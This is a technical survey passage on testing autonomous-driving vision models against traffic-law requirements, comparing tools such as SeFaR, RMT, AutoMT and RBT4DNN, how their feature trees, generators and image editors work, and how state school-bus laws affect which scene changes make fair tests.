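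$$\forall z:\quad \phi_x(\Delta(x,f,z)) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f,z))).$$

Ten edits per seed may miss many possible variations. Suppose the editing model paints cars teal in 2% of its outputs. The chance that a given seed gets no teal version in 10 edits is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so around 18 of 100 seeds would get at least one. If teal causes failures on most roads, the test will probably reveal it. But if teal causes failures only on wet roads at dusk, and 3 of the 100 seeds show such a scene, the test will more likely than not miss the problem. The frequency of each colour also depends on the editing model and may not match real traffic.

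Combined changes leave even more of the requirement untested. X includes edited images as well as original ones, so the formula also applies to a green car produced by an edit. If every single change from every image is safe, any chain of changes is safe, but a test that starts only from the original seeds checks only the first change in each chain. A model might pass with a silver sedan, a green sedan and a silver truck and still fail with a green truck. The change from green sedan to green truck violates the formula, but the tester finds it only by combining the changes or by using an edited image as a new seed. The statistical confidence that a finite run of passes can justify depends on how the tester draws the sample.

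### Relation to older definitions

The ideas in SeFaR's formula predate the tool. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the properties researchers had tried to establish for neural networks and sorted them into classes. Compliance belongs to the class called input-output relations, in which a condition on the input guarantees a condition on the output. Programmers have long specified ordinary software this way.

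Invariance is a relative of input-output robustness, which compares the outputs for similar inputs. With d for the distance between two images, β for a limit and ≈ for "similar", the global form is roughly

$$\forall x_1, x_2 \in X:\quad d(x_1,x_2) < \beta \ \Rightarrow\ N(x_1) \approx N(x_2).$$

The local form fixes one image and considers only its neighbours. Researchers usually measured d in pixels, which fits scene attributes poorly. Repainting a truck that fills half the frame changes a huge number of pixels and no duty, while changing the few pixels of a distant traffic light from red to green reverses what the driver should do. Seshia and colleagues therefore proposed measuring similarity between scenes instead. They write s for a description of a scene and R for the process that renders it as an image:

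$$\forall s, s':\quad s \approx s' \ \Rightarrow\ N(R(s)) \approx N(R(s')).$$

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) uses the same definition and typically treats two scenes as close if their numerical descriptions differ by less than a set amount. This works for the height of the sun or the position of a car, but it is hard to apply to a change of vehicle type because there is no obvious distance between a sedan and a truck. SeFaR doesn't need such a distance because any change to an irrelevant attribute counts, however large. The drawback is that SeFaR starts from an image and has no scene description s that a program could use to check whether the precondition still holds.

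Semantic invariance, another of the survey's classes, matches the first formula even more closely. It divides images into groups and requires the same output for every image in a group. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a network that must detect whether an image contains a car, regardless of the car's position or size. In a 2021 talk, Seshia kept semantic invariance as a separate class and divided robustness into local and global, and into syntactic and semantic. In those terms, SeFaR's formula is global and semantic, but any run of the tool is local because it explores the surroundings of particular seeds.

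The survey also sorts properties by the evidence needed to show a violation. One image and its output are enough to show that a model doesn't comply. Showing that it isn't invariant takes two images and their outputs, which makes invariance what computer scientists call a hyperproperty. SeFaR's formula also compares two images, but testing it is no harder than testing compliance once the tester has seeds that pass.

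### Requirements based on what people can see

None of these formulas limits how far a change may go. Weather is irrelevant to the school bus rule, but a tester could add so much fog that the bus vanishes from the picture. The bus is still on the road, so in one sense the precondition still holds, but no model could find it. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) sets the limit by experiment. Its principle is that a change that doesn't affect people's decisions shouldn't affect the model's.

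Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people original and altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether the picture contained a car. The eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur and changes in contrast, ranged from invisible to severe. A score between 0 and 1 measured how much each alteration degraded the image. For each kind, the researchers estimated the score at which people's answers became significantly worse. With frost on ImageNet photographs, people stayed accurate up to a score of 0.84. On the small, blurry images in the CIFAR-10 collection, they stayed accurate only up to 0.61, so a developer would need a new experiment for images from a car's camera. People who could look for longer than 200 milliseconds would probably tolerate more frost, which would make the requirement on the model stricter.

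Within the range of image alterations that people tolerate, the model must meet two requirements. Correctness-preservation requires its accuracy to be at least as high on altered images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires its outputs on altered and original images to agree at least as often as they do when the alteration is barely visible. Prediction-preservation can be checked without correct labels and is a statistical version of invariance.

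Both requirements concern averages, so they allow successes on some images to offset failures on others, which SeFaR's formula doesn't. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right. When frost is added, it gets five of those 90 wrong but five of the other ten right. Its accuracy is still 90%, so it satisfies correctness-preservation, but it violates the robustness formula five times. Correctness-preservation also has the weakness that model A exposed. Hu and colleagues give an example of a classifier that correctly labels one of three originals and two of six altered versions. Both accuracies are 33%, so the classifier passes.

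None of the 13 classifiers tested met either requirement with 95% confidence, partly because the statistical test was strict. ResNet50's accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points under random noise, with a standard error of 0.61 points, so it could have passed only by scoring about one point higher on noisy images than on clean ones. But its accuracy on clean images was already 99.53%. Other gaps were too large to explain this way. One CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 99.36% to 91.33% when the contrast changed within the range that people tolerate.

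Human vision can supplement the precondition but can't replace it, because being able to see an object doesn't determine whether a rule applies to it. If a tester repaints a yellow school bus white, people will still recognise a bus, but the Virginia statute will no longer cover it. For the fog test, the tester could apply the precondition and also keep only the images in which people can still see the bus and its stop sign. A model that accelerates on one of these images has failed where a human driver would have had enough information to obey the law.

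## Which scene attributes may be changed

The robustness formula applies only to changes in $F_\phi$, the set of irrelevant attributes, so the result of a test depends on what the tester puts in that set. If the set includes the type of the vehicle ahead, an edit can turn the stopped school bus into a sedan, and the bus rule no longer applies to the picture. Mozumder and colleagues offer no procedure for excluding such attributes. They leave domain experts to judge how each attribute bears on a requirement, because SeFaR describes attributes in everyday language. The tool relies on the experts to exclude every attribute the requirement mentions and everything below it in SeFaR's hierarchy.

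Taken literally, this assumption would rule out one of SeFaR's own tests, because requirement S1 mentions a vehicle in front and its tests change an attribute called VehicleInFront. The researchers chose attributes for the experiments by a more workable criterion, that nothing below the chosen attribute may influence whether the precondition holds. Colour and type qualify because a repainted car, or a truck in its place, is still a vehicle in front.

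Some unfair changes still meet this criterion. S3 requires the model to accelerate when its light is green and no vehicle is close in front. If an edit to the background puts a pedestrian on the road ahead, the precondition of S3 still holds, and a model that correctly brakes fails the test. To exclude such edits, the tester has to check what the law requires in the changed scene, as well as whether the precondition still holds.

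Some scene changes alter the driver's duty but leave the test valid. For example, SeFaR's list of vehicle types for S1 includes a bus. If an edit replaces the car ahead with a school bus that has its stop sign out, the driver's duty becomes stricter, but "not accelerate" is still correct, so a failure is still genuine.

Mozumder and colleagues also required the images to contain the thing to be changed, so they varied the vehicle in front only for S1. They changed the background for all the driving requirements and for the NASA rover, and changed the weather and surface elements for the Mars images. They call these choices a convenience sample of attributes they considered uncontroversial.

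### Feature trees

SeFaR stores its attributes in a "forest of feature trees". Each tree starts from a broad attribute, such as the vehicle in front, and branches into narrower ones, such as its colour and then particular colours. The tester writes the forest as a list of rules with this grammar:

```
id = (xor | or) '(' id (',' id)* (',' '_')? ')'
```

The name on the left is the parent, and the names in brackets are its children. The word `or` means that any combination of the children may be present at once, and `xor` means that at most one may be. An underscore at the end stands for further children that nobody has listed. These are some of the rules from the driving experiments:

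```
Background     = or(Natural, ManMade, _)
VehicleToLeft  = or(Type, Color, _)
VehicleInFront = or(Type, Color, _)
Color          = or(Black, Green, Blue, _)
Type           = xor(Truck, Bus, Sedan, _)
```

Type uses `xor` because a vehicle can't be both a truck and a sedan, while Color uses `or` because a vehicle can be both black and green. A name that never appears on the right of a rule is the root of a tree. No chain of rules may lead back to its starting point, so every branch ends.

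SeFaR refers to an attribute by its path from the root, such as VehicleInFront:Color:Green. The name Color alone would be ambiguous because it appears under both VehicleInFront and VehicleToLeft. Two paths together form a product. For example, the product of VehicleInFront:Type:Truck and VehicleInFront:Color:Green is a green truck in front.

For S1, the set of irrelevant attributes is

$$F_\phi = \{\text{VehicleInFront:Type},\ \text{VehicleInFront:Color},\ \text{Background}\}.$$

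Listing a path includes everything below it, and SeFaR works down from these broad attributes to the narrower ones that cause failures.

The underscore lets the tool find attributes that the tester didn't think of. In the tests of S1, a vision-language model identified a teal vehicle in many of the failing images, a colour missing from the original list. But the underscore also makes the experts' judgement less reliable, because they can't assess a child that nobody has named yet. Irrelevance passes down a tree only if it holds for everything that could appear there. For example, a man-made background may include traffic lights as well as houses and fences, and the preconditions of S2 and S3 are about traffic lights. Similarly, one tree in the Mars forest covers the natural elements of the surface, which include rocks, and the requirement for those images is to detect big rocks.

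### A forest for the school bus rule

The school bus requirement worked out earlier applies when a school bus is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, its stop sign is out, and nobody is directing traffic. A small forest for it could look like this:

```
VehicleToLeft = or(Type, Color)
Type          = xor(Sedan, Van, Truck)
Color         = or(Black, Green, Silver, _)
BusInFront    = or(FleetNumber, WindowReflections)
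Roadside      = or(Trees, Houses, Fences)
Weather       = xor(Clear, Overcast, LightRain)
```

BusInFront has no branches for type or colour. The path VehicleToLeft:Color allows a tester to repaint the car in the next lane, but no path allows repainting the bus. Paths are more useful than bare names here because only the bus's colour is relevant.

Only the list of colours has an underscore, because no colour of a neighbouring car can remove the duty to stop. An open list of roadside objects could produce a crossing guard waving drivers past the bus, which would make the precondition false. An open list of weather could produce fog thick enough to hide the stop sign. But with these lists closed, SeFaR could make no discovery like the teal cars among roadside objects or weather. A tester who wants such discoveries can leave the lists open and check each generated picture against the precondition.

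### Hard cases

Whether an attribute is irrelevant depends on which of three questions the tester is asking:

- **Law:** does the driver's duty stay the same after the change?
- **Visibility:** can someone looking at the changed picture still tell that the duty applies?
- **Training data:** did the attribute merely tend to occur together with the duty in the images the model learned from?

A fair test changes a legally irrelevant attribute and leaves the visible evidence intact. The test is most likely to find a fault if the attribute was correlated with the right answer in the training images, because the model may have learned to rely on it. An attribute can meet some of these three criteria and not others.

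In Virginia, the duty to stop for a school bus depends on its yellow paint, so painting the bus white removes that duty even if children are climbing out. The Code of Virginia's *Paint and lettering on school bus* section also reserves the yellow paint and lettering for school buses. The Texas section on passing a school bus doesn't mention colour, so under that section the paint is mainly a visual cue.

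A bus's paint can also look a different colour in the picture. At sunset a yellow bus may look orange, but the duty is unchanged. A tester who wants that variation should tell the editing model to change the light but not the paint. A developer may still want to know what the model does behind a white bus that is letting children off, but that needs a separate requirement about pedestrians.

The legal effect of a folded stop arm or a median depends on the state. California's rule, § 22454 of its Vehicle Code, is in some ways the narrowest of the three. According to FindLaw's copy of the statute, drivers must stop if the school bus is displaying a flashing red light and, if it has a stop arm, the arm as well. The California Highway Patrol summarises the duty in the same way. The table shows how four edits affect this duty. In the first two, the bus is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and children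 are getting off. In the last two, the bus is facing the ego vehicle on the other side of the road with its lights flashing and its stop arm out.

| Edit | Virginia | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold the stop arm, leave the red lights flashing | duty remains | duty remains | duty ends, if read literally |
| Fold the stop arm and switch off the lights | duty remains | duty ends | duty ends |
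| Add a grass median between the directions | duty ends | duty ends | duty ends |
| Add a left-turn lane between the directions | duty remains | duty remains | duty remains, unless the road counts as a multiple-lane highway |

In Virginia, folding the bus's stop arm doesn't change the driver's legal duty to stop, because the Virginia DMV tells drivers to stop for a bus that is loading or unloading even if its lights and stop sign are off. But with the arm folded and the lights off, the only visible evidence of loading or unloading may be a child on the steps. If the child is out of view, the picture shows an ordinary bus in traffic. The requirement above avoids this problem because its precondition names the stop sign, so a picture with the arm folded falls outside the requirement in every state.

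A median is relevant only if the bus is on the other side of it. Adding a median changes nothing for a bus ahead in the ego vehicle's own lane, so the same edit can be fair for one requirement and unfair for another. Some details of the median are also irrelevant. For example, under the Code of Virginia, gaps that let vehicles turn or cross don't restore the duty to stop.

**Fog that hides the lights.** Fog doesn't change the duty to stop in any of the three states, so it makes a fair test if people can still see the stop sign. But attributes aren't always independent. The Code of Virginia's *Warning lights on school buses* section allows buses to carry extra flashing white or amber lights. A bus that has them must switch them on in fog when it is carrying schoolchildren, although these lights alone don't oblige other drivers to stop. If the editing model adds fog and keeps everything else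 the same, as SeFaR instructs it to, the bus in the new picture may have its extra lights off when the law requires them on. The test is still fair, but the scene should be rare on real roads.

Under requirement S5, the model must not steer left when the ego vehicle is in the leftmost lane and not in an intersection. SeFaR tested S5 by changing the background and found the attribute TrafficLightPole among the man-made objects. Tests that changed this attribute failed 26.7% of the time, which Mozumder and colleagues treat as evidence that the model isn't robust.

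Legally, a traffic-light pole doesn't put a car in an intersection. The car may still be approaching the lights, or the lights may serve a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block. But lights close overhead suggest that the car has reached a junction, and the editing model may add a side road or a stop line to match. Poles and left turns probably also occur together in the training data, because both are usually found at junctions. If the road in the edited picture runs straight on with no crossing, the vision model has learned a misleading association, and SeFaR has found a real fault. If the edit has turned the scene into an intersection, S5 doesn't apply and the failure is false. A tester could tell these cases apart by adding poles only where the lane markings continue without a break.

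The same pole would be a bad choice for S3 under any interpretation, because a new light showing red could make it unclear whether the ego vehicle's lane has a green light.

### Changes that should alter the output

The attributes that a robustness test must leave unchanged are useful for the opposite kind of test, in which the tester changes a relevant attribute and checks that the output changes in the right direction.

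DeepTest's relation required the steering angle to stay nearly the same after a change such as fog. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *RMT*, pointed out that relations of this kind can't express a traffic rule such as slowing down for a pedestrian. Their tool lets a tester write rules in English, such as one that requires the car to cut its speed by at least 30% when a pedestrian is added at the roadside. A program picks out the object to add and the expected change, and turns the rule into a formula. With x₁ for the speed the model predicts on the original image and x₂ for its prediction on the altered one, the pedestrian rule becomes

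$$\frac{x_1 - x_2}{x_1} \ge 0.3.$$

A rule that an output should stay the same becomes |x₁ − x₂| ≤ δ, where δ is a tolerance.

Deng and colleagues trained three network designs to predict speed and steering from German road images. On ordinary test images, the designs were about equally accurate, with average speed errors of 3.02 to 3.30 and average steering errors of 2.65 to 2.73 degrees. The table gives the percentage of tests that each design failed.

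| Change | Expected result | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pedestrian at the roadside | slow down | 55 | 9 | 13 |
| Add a speed limit sign | slow down | 57 | 9 | 15 |
| Turn day into night | slow down | 93 | 29 | 24 |
| Remove the lane lines | same steering | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Replace buildings with trees | same steering | 1 | 42 | 0 |

Epoch does almost as well as ResNet101 on the last two rows, but it is by far the worst of the three when the output should change. A network that hardly reacts to what is in the picture would be expected to show this pattern. If adding a pedestrian raised or lowered the predicted speed at random, the network would fail about half the pedestrian tests, and Epoch failed 55%. Speed and steering came from separate training runs, so the comparison is between designs rather than individual trained networks.

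A model can also pass a "slow down" rule by slowing only slightly, because the table counts any drop in speed as a pass. When Deng and colleagues required a drop of at least 10%, ResNet101's failure rate for pedestrians rose from 13% to 89%, because it had slowed by less than 10% in most of the tests it had passed.

A change to the scene can matter for one of a model's outputs but not another. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique, 2025) added snow to images from a driving simulator and expected the model's path to stay the same, because snow doesn't move the road. The model broke this expectation much more often in cases that led to a crash (141 of 196) than in cases that didn't (72 of 480). A test of speed should expect the model to slow down, as a careful driver would in snow.

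*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) divides its relations into two groups. One group expects speed to fall, for instance when rain starts, and the other expects steering to stay the same. Some relations in the second group are debatable. For example, one requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when the obstacle is made larger, but a wider obstacle may need a wider swerve.

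### AutoMT: from rulebook to altered scene

RMT needed people to choose the rules and write them out. A team that included two of its authors later automated the work with language models. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, started from official rulebooks, in which they identified 38 rules from Germany and 72 from California. Their tool, AutoMT, turns each rule into a relation with three parts. For a rule about red lights, the result is:

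- **Given** that the ego vehicle approaches an intersection,
- **when** AutoMT adds a red light at the roadside,
- **then** the ego vehicle should slow down.

The "given" part prevents mismatches such as applying a school-zone rule to a motorway. AutoMT fills in all three parts from a fixed vocabulary, which the researchers drew up with a language model and refined with two driving experts. The vocabulary allows only four expected behaviours: slow down, turn left, turn right and keep the current state. AutoMT can therefore express both relevant and irrelevant changes.

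Three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B) each propose a relation for every traffic rule. AutoMT checks each proposal with three yes/no questions, including whether the rule supports it, and keeps the proposal with the best score. To make a test, AutoMT uses a vision-language model to describe the time of day, weather, road type and objects in a short driving clip. It combines this description with the car's recorded speed and steering and looks for a relation that fits, preferring those it has used least. It then edits an image from the clip and generates a new clip from the edited image.

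Liang and colleagues applied the tool to 217 clips from Germany and 167 from California. Three experts in this kind of testing agreed that the relation matched the rule in over 93% of their ratings for each region. Their objections mostly concerned the state of the ego vehicle. One relation required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appeared, which makes no sense if the car is already below 50. Another required it to keep its speed when a light turned green, which would leave a stopped car where it was. AutoMT's matching step is meant to avoid both problems by choosing clips in which the car is above the limit for the speed sign and already moving for the green light.

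The researchers compared AutoMT with three other ways of producing relations. In the first, GPT-4o wrote a relation directly from the clip. In the second, GPT-4o also had the traffic rules but not the fixed vocabulary. The third used nine relations that experts wrote for earlier tools. An edited clip counted as valid if the road type stayed the same, the relation was logically consistent and the intended change was visible. The last column gives the lowest and highest shares of tests that the six driving models failed in the two regions.

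| Source of relations | Valid, Germany | Valid, California | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMT | 40.7% | 47.9% | 9.1–27.8% |
| Nine relations by experts | 50.4% | 38.8% | 4.9–16.3% |
| GPT-4o with traffic rules | 31.5% | 19.6% | 3.7–16.2% |
| GPT-4o without traffic rules | 36.1% | 32.1% | 6.4–13.3% |

More than half of AutoMT's edited clips were invalid, usually because the intended change wasn't visible. Giving GPT-4o the traffic rules without the fixed vocabulary made its results worse, because it wrote instructions too detailed for the image editor to follow. AutoMT's main advantage was variety, with 46 different kinds of change in its valid clips compared with nine for the experts' relations.

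For each of the six driving models, in both regions, AutoMT's relations produced more failures than any of the alternatives. The failure rate also depends on how demanding the relations are, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a better test. AutoMT added collisions and dust storms, which the experts' list didn't include. To see whether the failures were real, Liang and colleagues showed 118 pairs of clips to 15 licensed drivers and asked whether the model's response was reasonable. The drivers' verdict matched AutoMT's in 66.2% of cases. They considered about a third of the failures reasonable driving and objected to about a third of the passes.

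Two of the disagreements show how hard it is to say how a model should respond to a relevant change. After AutoMT added a red light, a model slowed down and passed the test, but drivers thought it should have stopped. After AutoMT added snow, a model kept its speed and failed the test, but drivers thought the road looked safe enough for that speed.

One of AutoMT's relations adds a school bus with its hazard lights on, and the car should then slow down. Slowing down is a sensible precaution, but California's law refers to flashing red lights, not hazard lights, and requires drivers to stop where it applies.

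### A model that always brakes

A driving model that ignores its camera, brakes constantly and always steers straight ahead meets six of the seven driving requirements on every image, so no change to any attribute can make it fail them. It never accelerates behind a close car, so it satisfies S1. It decelerates at every red light, so it satisfies S2. Its steering is always zero, which S4 to S7 all allow.

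The exception is S3, which requires acceleration on green. A direct compliance test would immediately show that the model fails, but SeFaR would have no passing image to start from.

A policy of this kind can also look good in a driving simulator. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) compared several simple policies on a simulated highway. One that used no visual information and always chose "slow" crashed in 3.1% of its runs and travelled 514 metres on average. A scripted controller that knew the exact positions of the other cars crashed in 37.5% and travelled 445 metres, though the researchers acknowledge that this controller was weak.

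Some of the vision-language models that de Curtò and colleagues tested behaved in much the same way. Qwen3.5-9B chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in only one of 12 runs. To find out whether such models were using the picture, the researchers flipped the road to swap its left and right lanes. A model that had decided to steer left should now steer right. The best of six models changed direction correctly in 13.4% of cases. A conventional image-processing program did so in all ten of its cases, so the pictures contained the necessary information.

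The existing driving requirements provide one test of this kind. The seed image shows a green light with a car 8 metres ahead, so S1 forbids the model from accelerating. The edit removes the car, and S3 then requires the model to accelerate. A model that always brakes or always accelerates therefore fails on one of the two images.

The school bus rule needs a different pair of images. S1 already forbids accelerating behind any vehicle within 10 metres in the same lane, so a model that can't tell a school bus from a sedan could pass the bus requirement written above. An oncoming bus on an undivided two-lane road makes a better test, because an ordinary oncoming truck gives the driver no reason to slow down. If x_truck is the scene with the truck and x_bus is the same scene with a school bus in its place, lights flashing and stop sign out, the model's acceleration a should satisfy

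$$a(x_{\text{bus}}) \le a(x_{\text{truck}}) - \delta,$$

where δ is the smallest difference that the tester accepts as a real response. A model that always brakes fails this test, as does one that brakes equally hard for every large oncoming vehicle. A model that passes may still be relying on something incidental, such as the trees beside the road, so the tester then keeps the bus, changes the trees and checks that the model still slows down.

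## How the changed images are made

To compare how a model responds to an oncoming truck and to an oncoming school bus, a tester needs two pictures that differ only in the vehicle, and such pairs almost never occur in real traffic. A tester can build both scenes in a simulator, generate new scenes from a written description, or edit one picture into the other. SeFaR's driving tests use all three methods. The original road scenes come from the CARLA simulator, an image generator trained on those scenes produces the seed images, and an editing model changes the seed images.

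### Scenes built in a simulator

A simulator holds the lane and position of every vehicle, so a program can check the precondition of S1 without analysing the image. The tester can also change one entry in the simulator's description of the scene and leave the rest alone. If the tester changes the silver car's paint to green, the car stays 8 metres away, and the image changes only where the paint or its reflection is visible.

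Mozumder and colleagues cite Scenic, a programming language for describing whole families of scenes. A Scenic program lists the objects in a scene and gives ranges for properties such as distance, and the software draws scenes at random from those ranges. In simplified form, a program for S1 could read:

```
ego  = new Car
lead = new Car ahead of ego by Range(4, 10),
       with color Uniform(silver, green, blue)
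```

On a straight road, every scene from this program satisfies the precondition of S1.

A simulator can show only what someone has modelled. He, Pittaluga and colleagues (2025) point out in *LangDriveCTRL* that CARLA and a similar simulator, AirSim, rely on hand-made 3D models and on engineers to script each scenario. A school bus test would need a model of a bus with working lamps and a stop sign that folds out. Mozumder and colleagues argue in the SeFaR paper that failures in use often come from changes in weather, lighting or terrain that a simulator's settings don't cover.

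This objection is weaker for the colour of a car. SeFaR's driving model was trained on images from CARLA, where a script can set a vehicle's colour. A tester could check any failure that SeFaR attributes to colour by rendering the same scene twice in CARLA, once with a silver car and once with a green one. If the model failed on the edited pictures but not on the rendered ones, the editing would be a more likely cause than the colour.

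### Generating scenes from a precondition

For S1, RBT4DNN makes its test images in four steps:

1. **Label.** A program uses the scene graphs to attach glossary terms to each of the 10,885 CARLA images.
2. **Filter.** The program keeps the images whose terms satisfy the precondition, and gives them all the same caption, "a vehicle is within 10 meters, in front, and in the same lane".
3. **Fine-tune.** The captioned images serve as extra training data for the image generator Flux.
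4. **Sample.** The tester gives the fine-tuned generator the precondition as a prompt and fresh random noise for each new picture.

With D for the original images, g(x) for the terms attached to image x, and p for the precondition, the training set is

$$D_p = \{(x, p) : x \in D \text{ and } g(x) \text{ satisfies } p\}.$$

A test image is then G(p, z), where G is the fine-tuned generator and z is the noise.

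Flux has 12 billion parameters, and a rare precondition may leave only a few hundred images to train on. Mozumder and colleagues therefore used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If W is one of the generator's weight matrices, with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and r is small. For a matrix of 3,000 by 3,000 and r = 16, this means training 96,000 numbers instead of 9 million. Each driving requirement got its own set of added matrices, which took 82.5 minutes on average to train on one A100 graphics processor. In tests on handwritten digits, a single set for all the requirements produced pictures that matched the preconditions less often.

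Fine-tuning was necessary because prompting alone didn't work well enough. Mozumder and colleagues tried several prompts for the original Flux, and the best combined the precondition with a phrase such as "An image from a camera mounted at the top of a car's windshield". The pictures seemed to satisfy the precondition, but some showed cars driving the wrong way, and the camera's vertical viewpoint varied between pictures. This variation is a problem for a rule about distance, because a driving model trained with one fixed camera can learn to judge distance from how low a car sits in the frame. A different camera angle would make that judgement unreliable.

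The researchers measured realism with the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). A standard vision network converts each picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and KID measures how far the generated pictures, as a group, are from the training pictures on these numbers. The researchers measured diversity by using Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare how often the glossary terms occur in the two sets. Both measures are close to zero when the two sets are alike.

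| | KID, prompt only | KID, fine-tuned | Divergence, prompt only | Divergence, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.149 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 0.043 |
| S2 | 0.242 | 0.038 | 0.244 | 0.036 |
| S3 | 0.312 | 0.035 | 0.217 | 0.048 |
| S4 | 0.123 | 0.041 | 0.223 | 0.023 |
| S5 | 0.113 | 0.048 | 0.135 | 0.036 |
| S6 | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.186 | 0.038 |
| S7 | 0.177 | 0.039 | 0.296 | 0.024 |

Fine-tuning cut KID by 75% on average over the seven requirements. It cut KID by only 26% for pictures of faces, even with labels written by people. Mozumder and colleagues suggest that Flux already generated faces well because its training data included so many of them.

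The comparison set consists of CARLA images, so a low KID means that the pictures look like the simulator's. That suits a model trained on CARLA but is little evidence that the pictures resemble real streets. A generator that copied its training images would also do very well on both measures. The driving terms describe lanes, distances and signals, so a generator could make every car silver without affecting the diversity score.

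The generator also had trouble with exact distances. S3 applies only if there is no vehicle within 10 metres in front in the same lane. But when the researchers inspected 30 of the pictures on which the driving model had failed S3, all 30 showed a vehicle that close. They note that even a person would struggle to tell 9.5 metres from 10.5. To fix the problem, they removed the training images with a vehicle 16 to 25 metres ahead and retrained the generator. Only one of the next 1,000 tests failed, and S3 did not apply to that picture either.

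The remedy made the test cleaner but left out part of S3, which also requires the model to accelerate on green when the nearest car is 20 metres ahead. The new training set had no examples of that scene. In a simulator, the tester could have kept this case by setting the distance to 20 metres.

### Editing a seed image

Each picture from RBT4DNN is a new scene, so when the model fails on one, it is hard to tell which attribute was responsible. SeFaR keeps the scene and edits one attribute at a time. Its algorithm, PerturbAndCheck, takes the model under test N, the seed images D, the attributes F, an editing operator, the postcondition and the number of edits J. In plain form it reads:

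```
1  for each attribute f in F:
2      failures = empty list
3      for each seed image x in D:
4          repeat J times:
5              x' = edit(x, f)
6              if N(x') violates the postcondition:
7                  add the pair (x, x') to failures
8      results[f] = failures
9  return results
```

J was 10 in the experiments. Line 5 calls the editing model. Line 6 runs the driving model on the result and, for S1, checks whether the acceleration is above zero. If it is, line 7 saves the seed with the edited image so that a vision-language model can later look for the differences between them.

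Besides leaving the precondition unchecked, the loop doesn't check whether the edit changed the attribute at all.

Mozumder and colleagues set three conditions for the editing operator. Its images should differ from the seed only in the chosen attribute, cover a range of values for that attribute, and look realistic beside the rest of the dataset. To meet these conditions, they chose Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which ranked among the top three open-source editors on a public leaderboard and in their preliminary trials did better than a version of Flux made for editing.

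The editor needs a written instruction for each attribute. The researchers give ChatGPT a template and a description of the attribute, and ChatGPT writes a prompt that asks for the change and a negative prompt that lists unwanted changes. Diffusion models commonly use a negative prompt by predicting the noise in the picture twice at every step, once with each prompt, and combining the predictions:

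$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{-} + w\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-}).$$

Here ε₊ is the prediction with the prompt, ε₋ is the prediction with the negative prompt, and w is a number above 1. The formula pushes the image away from the unwanted changes but can't guarantee that none appear.

Mozumder and colleagues took the seeds for the driving tests from RBT4DNN's fine-tuned generators, not directly from CARLA. Each test picture is therefore an image of a simulated road that Flux generated and Qwen edited. The simulator records every vehicle's position, but a generated picture has no such record, so the tester has to estimate the distance to the car ahead from the pixels. The NASA rover's seeds also came from a generator, because many of its photographs were near-identical consecutive frames. The Mars seeds were real photographs with labels.

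Starting from seeds that pass helps to rule out Flux as the cause of a failure, but Qwen may still change the style of the image along with the colour. To measure this effect, the tester could use Qwen to repaint the silver car silver as a control, then run the model on the result. If the model started to accelerate, the editing process would be the cause.

### Whole-image edits and masked edits

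An editor that redraws the whole image can alter any part of it, but a mask limits the change to a marked region. In *HorizonWeaver*, Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) built an editor for road scenes that attaches an instruction, such as "replace the car with a green truck", to every pixel in the box around the chosen object. To discourage unwanted changes, they also trained it to return the picture unaltered when given a blank mask, and to recover the original after making an edit and then the reverse edit.

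The researchers compared their editor with Qwen-Image-Edit, which is from the same family as SeFaR's editor, and with UltraEdit, which accepts a plain mask. The table gives the average difference in pixel values between each editor's picture and a target picture, so lower values are better.

| Editor | One object changed | Weather, season or time of day changed | Both kinds of change, real photographs |
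|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.158 | 0.262 | 0.187 |
| UltraEdit | 0.034 | 0.188 | 0.221 |
| HorizonWeaver | 0.030 | 0.103 | 0.196 |

The first column is the most relevant to SeFaR's colour tests. Soroco and colleagues made its target images by editing a small crop around one object and blending it back into the photograph, which left the rest unchanged. Much of Qwen's error must therefore come from changes outside the crop. But the comparison favours HorizonWeaver, because it had trained on pairs made the same way and Qwen received its instructions only as text. Shifting the whole picture by a few pixels would also raise the error without changing the scene. Qwen has the lowest error in the last column, where the targets are photographs from another drive past the same spot.

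For a rule with a 10-metre limit, errors in apparent distance matter more than errors in pixel values. The researchers used a program to estimate depth in the edited pictures and compared the estimates with laser measurements of the original scene. The standard score is the percentage of estimates within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. HorizonWeaver scored 67.7%, UltraEdit 60.1% and Qwen 58.8%. The depth program also makes mistakes, so the differences between editors are more informative than the scores themselves. The tolerance is also too wide to determine whether S1 applies, because at a true distance of 10 metres it accepts any estimate from 8 to 12.5 metres.

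Limiting an edit to a masked area can also cause problems. If a tester masks a silver car and turns it green, its reflection in the next car's door stays silver. A truck that replaces a sedan has to fit in the box drawn for the sedan, which may make the truck look further away. A box may also include part of another object. For example, a school bus's stop sign swings out on the left, so a box around a car in the lane to the left could include the sign. Tracing the car's outline instead of drawing a box would avoid this. Weather can't be confined to a small region, so changing it requires editing the whole image.

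A compromise is to redraw the whole image but keep its layout. In *DILLEMA*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues have one model describe the image in words. A language model then rewrites the description, for example by turning a yellow bird into a blue one, and a diffusion model generates a new image from the rewritten text and a line drawing of the original's edges. The edges keep objects where they were. The researchers argue that without them, a tester couldn't tell whether a failure came from the model being tested or from a distorted scene.

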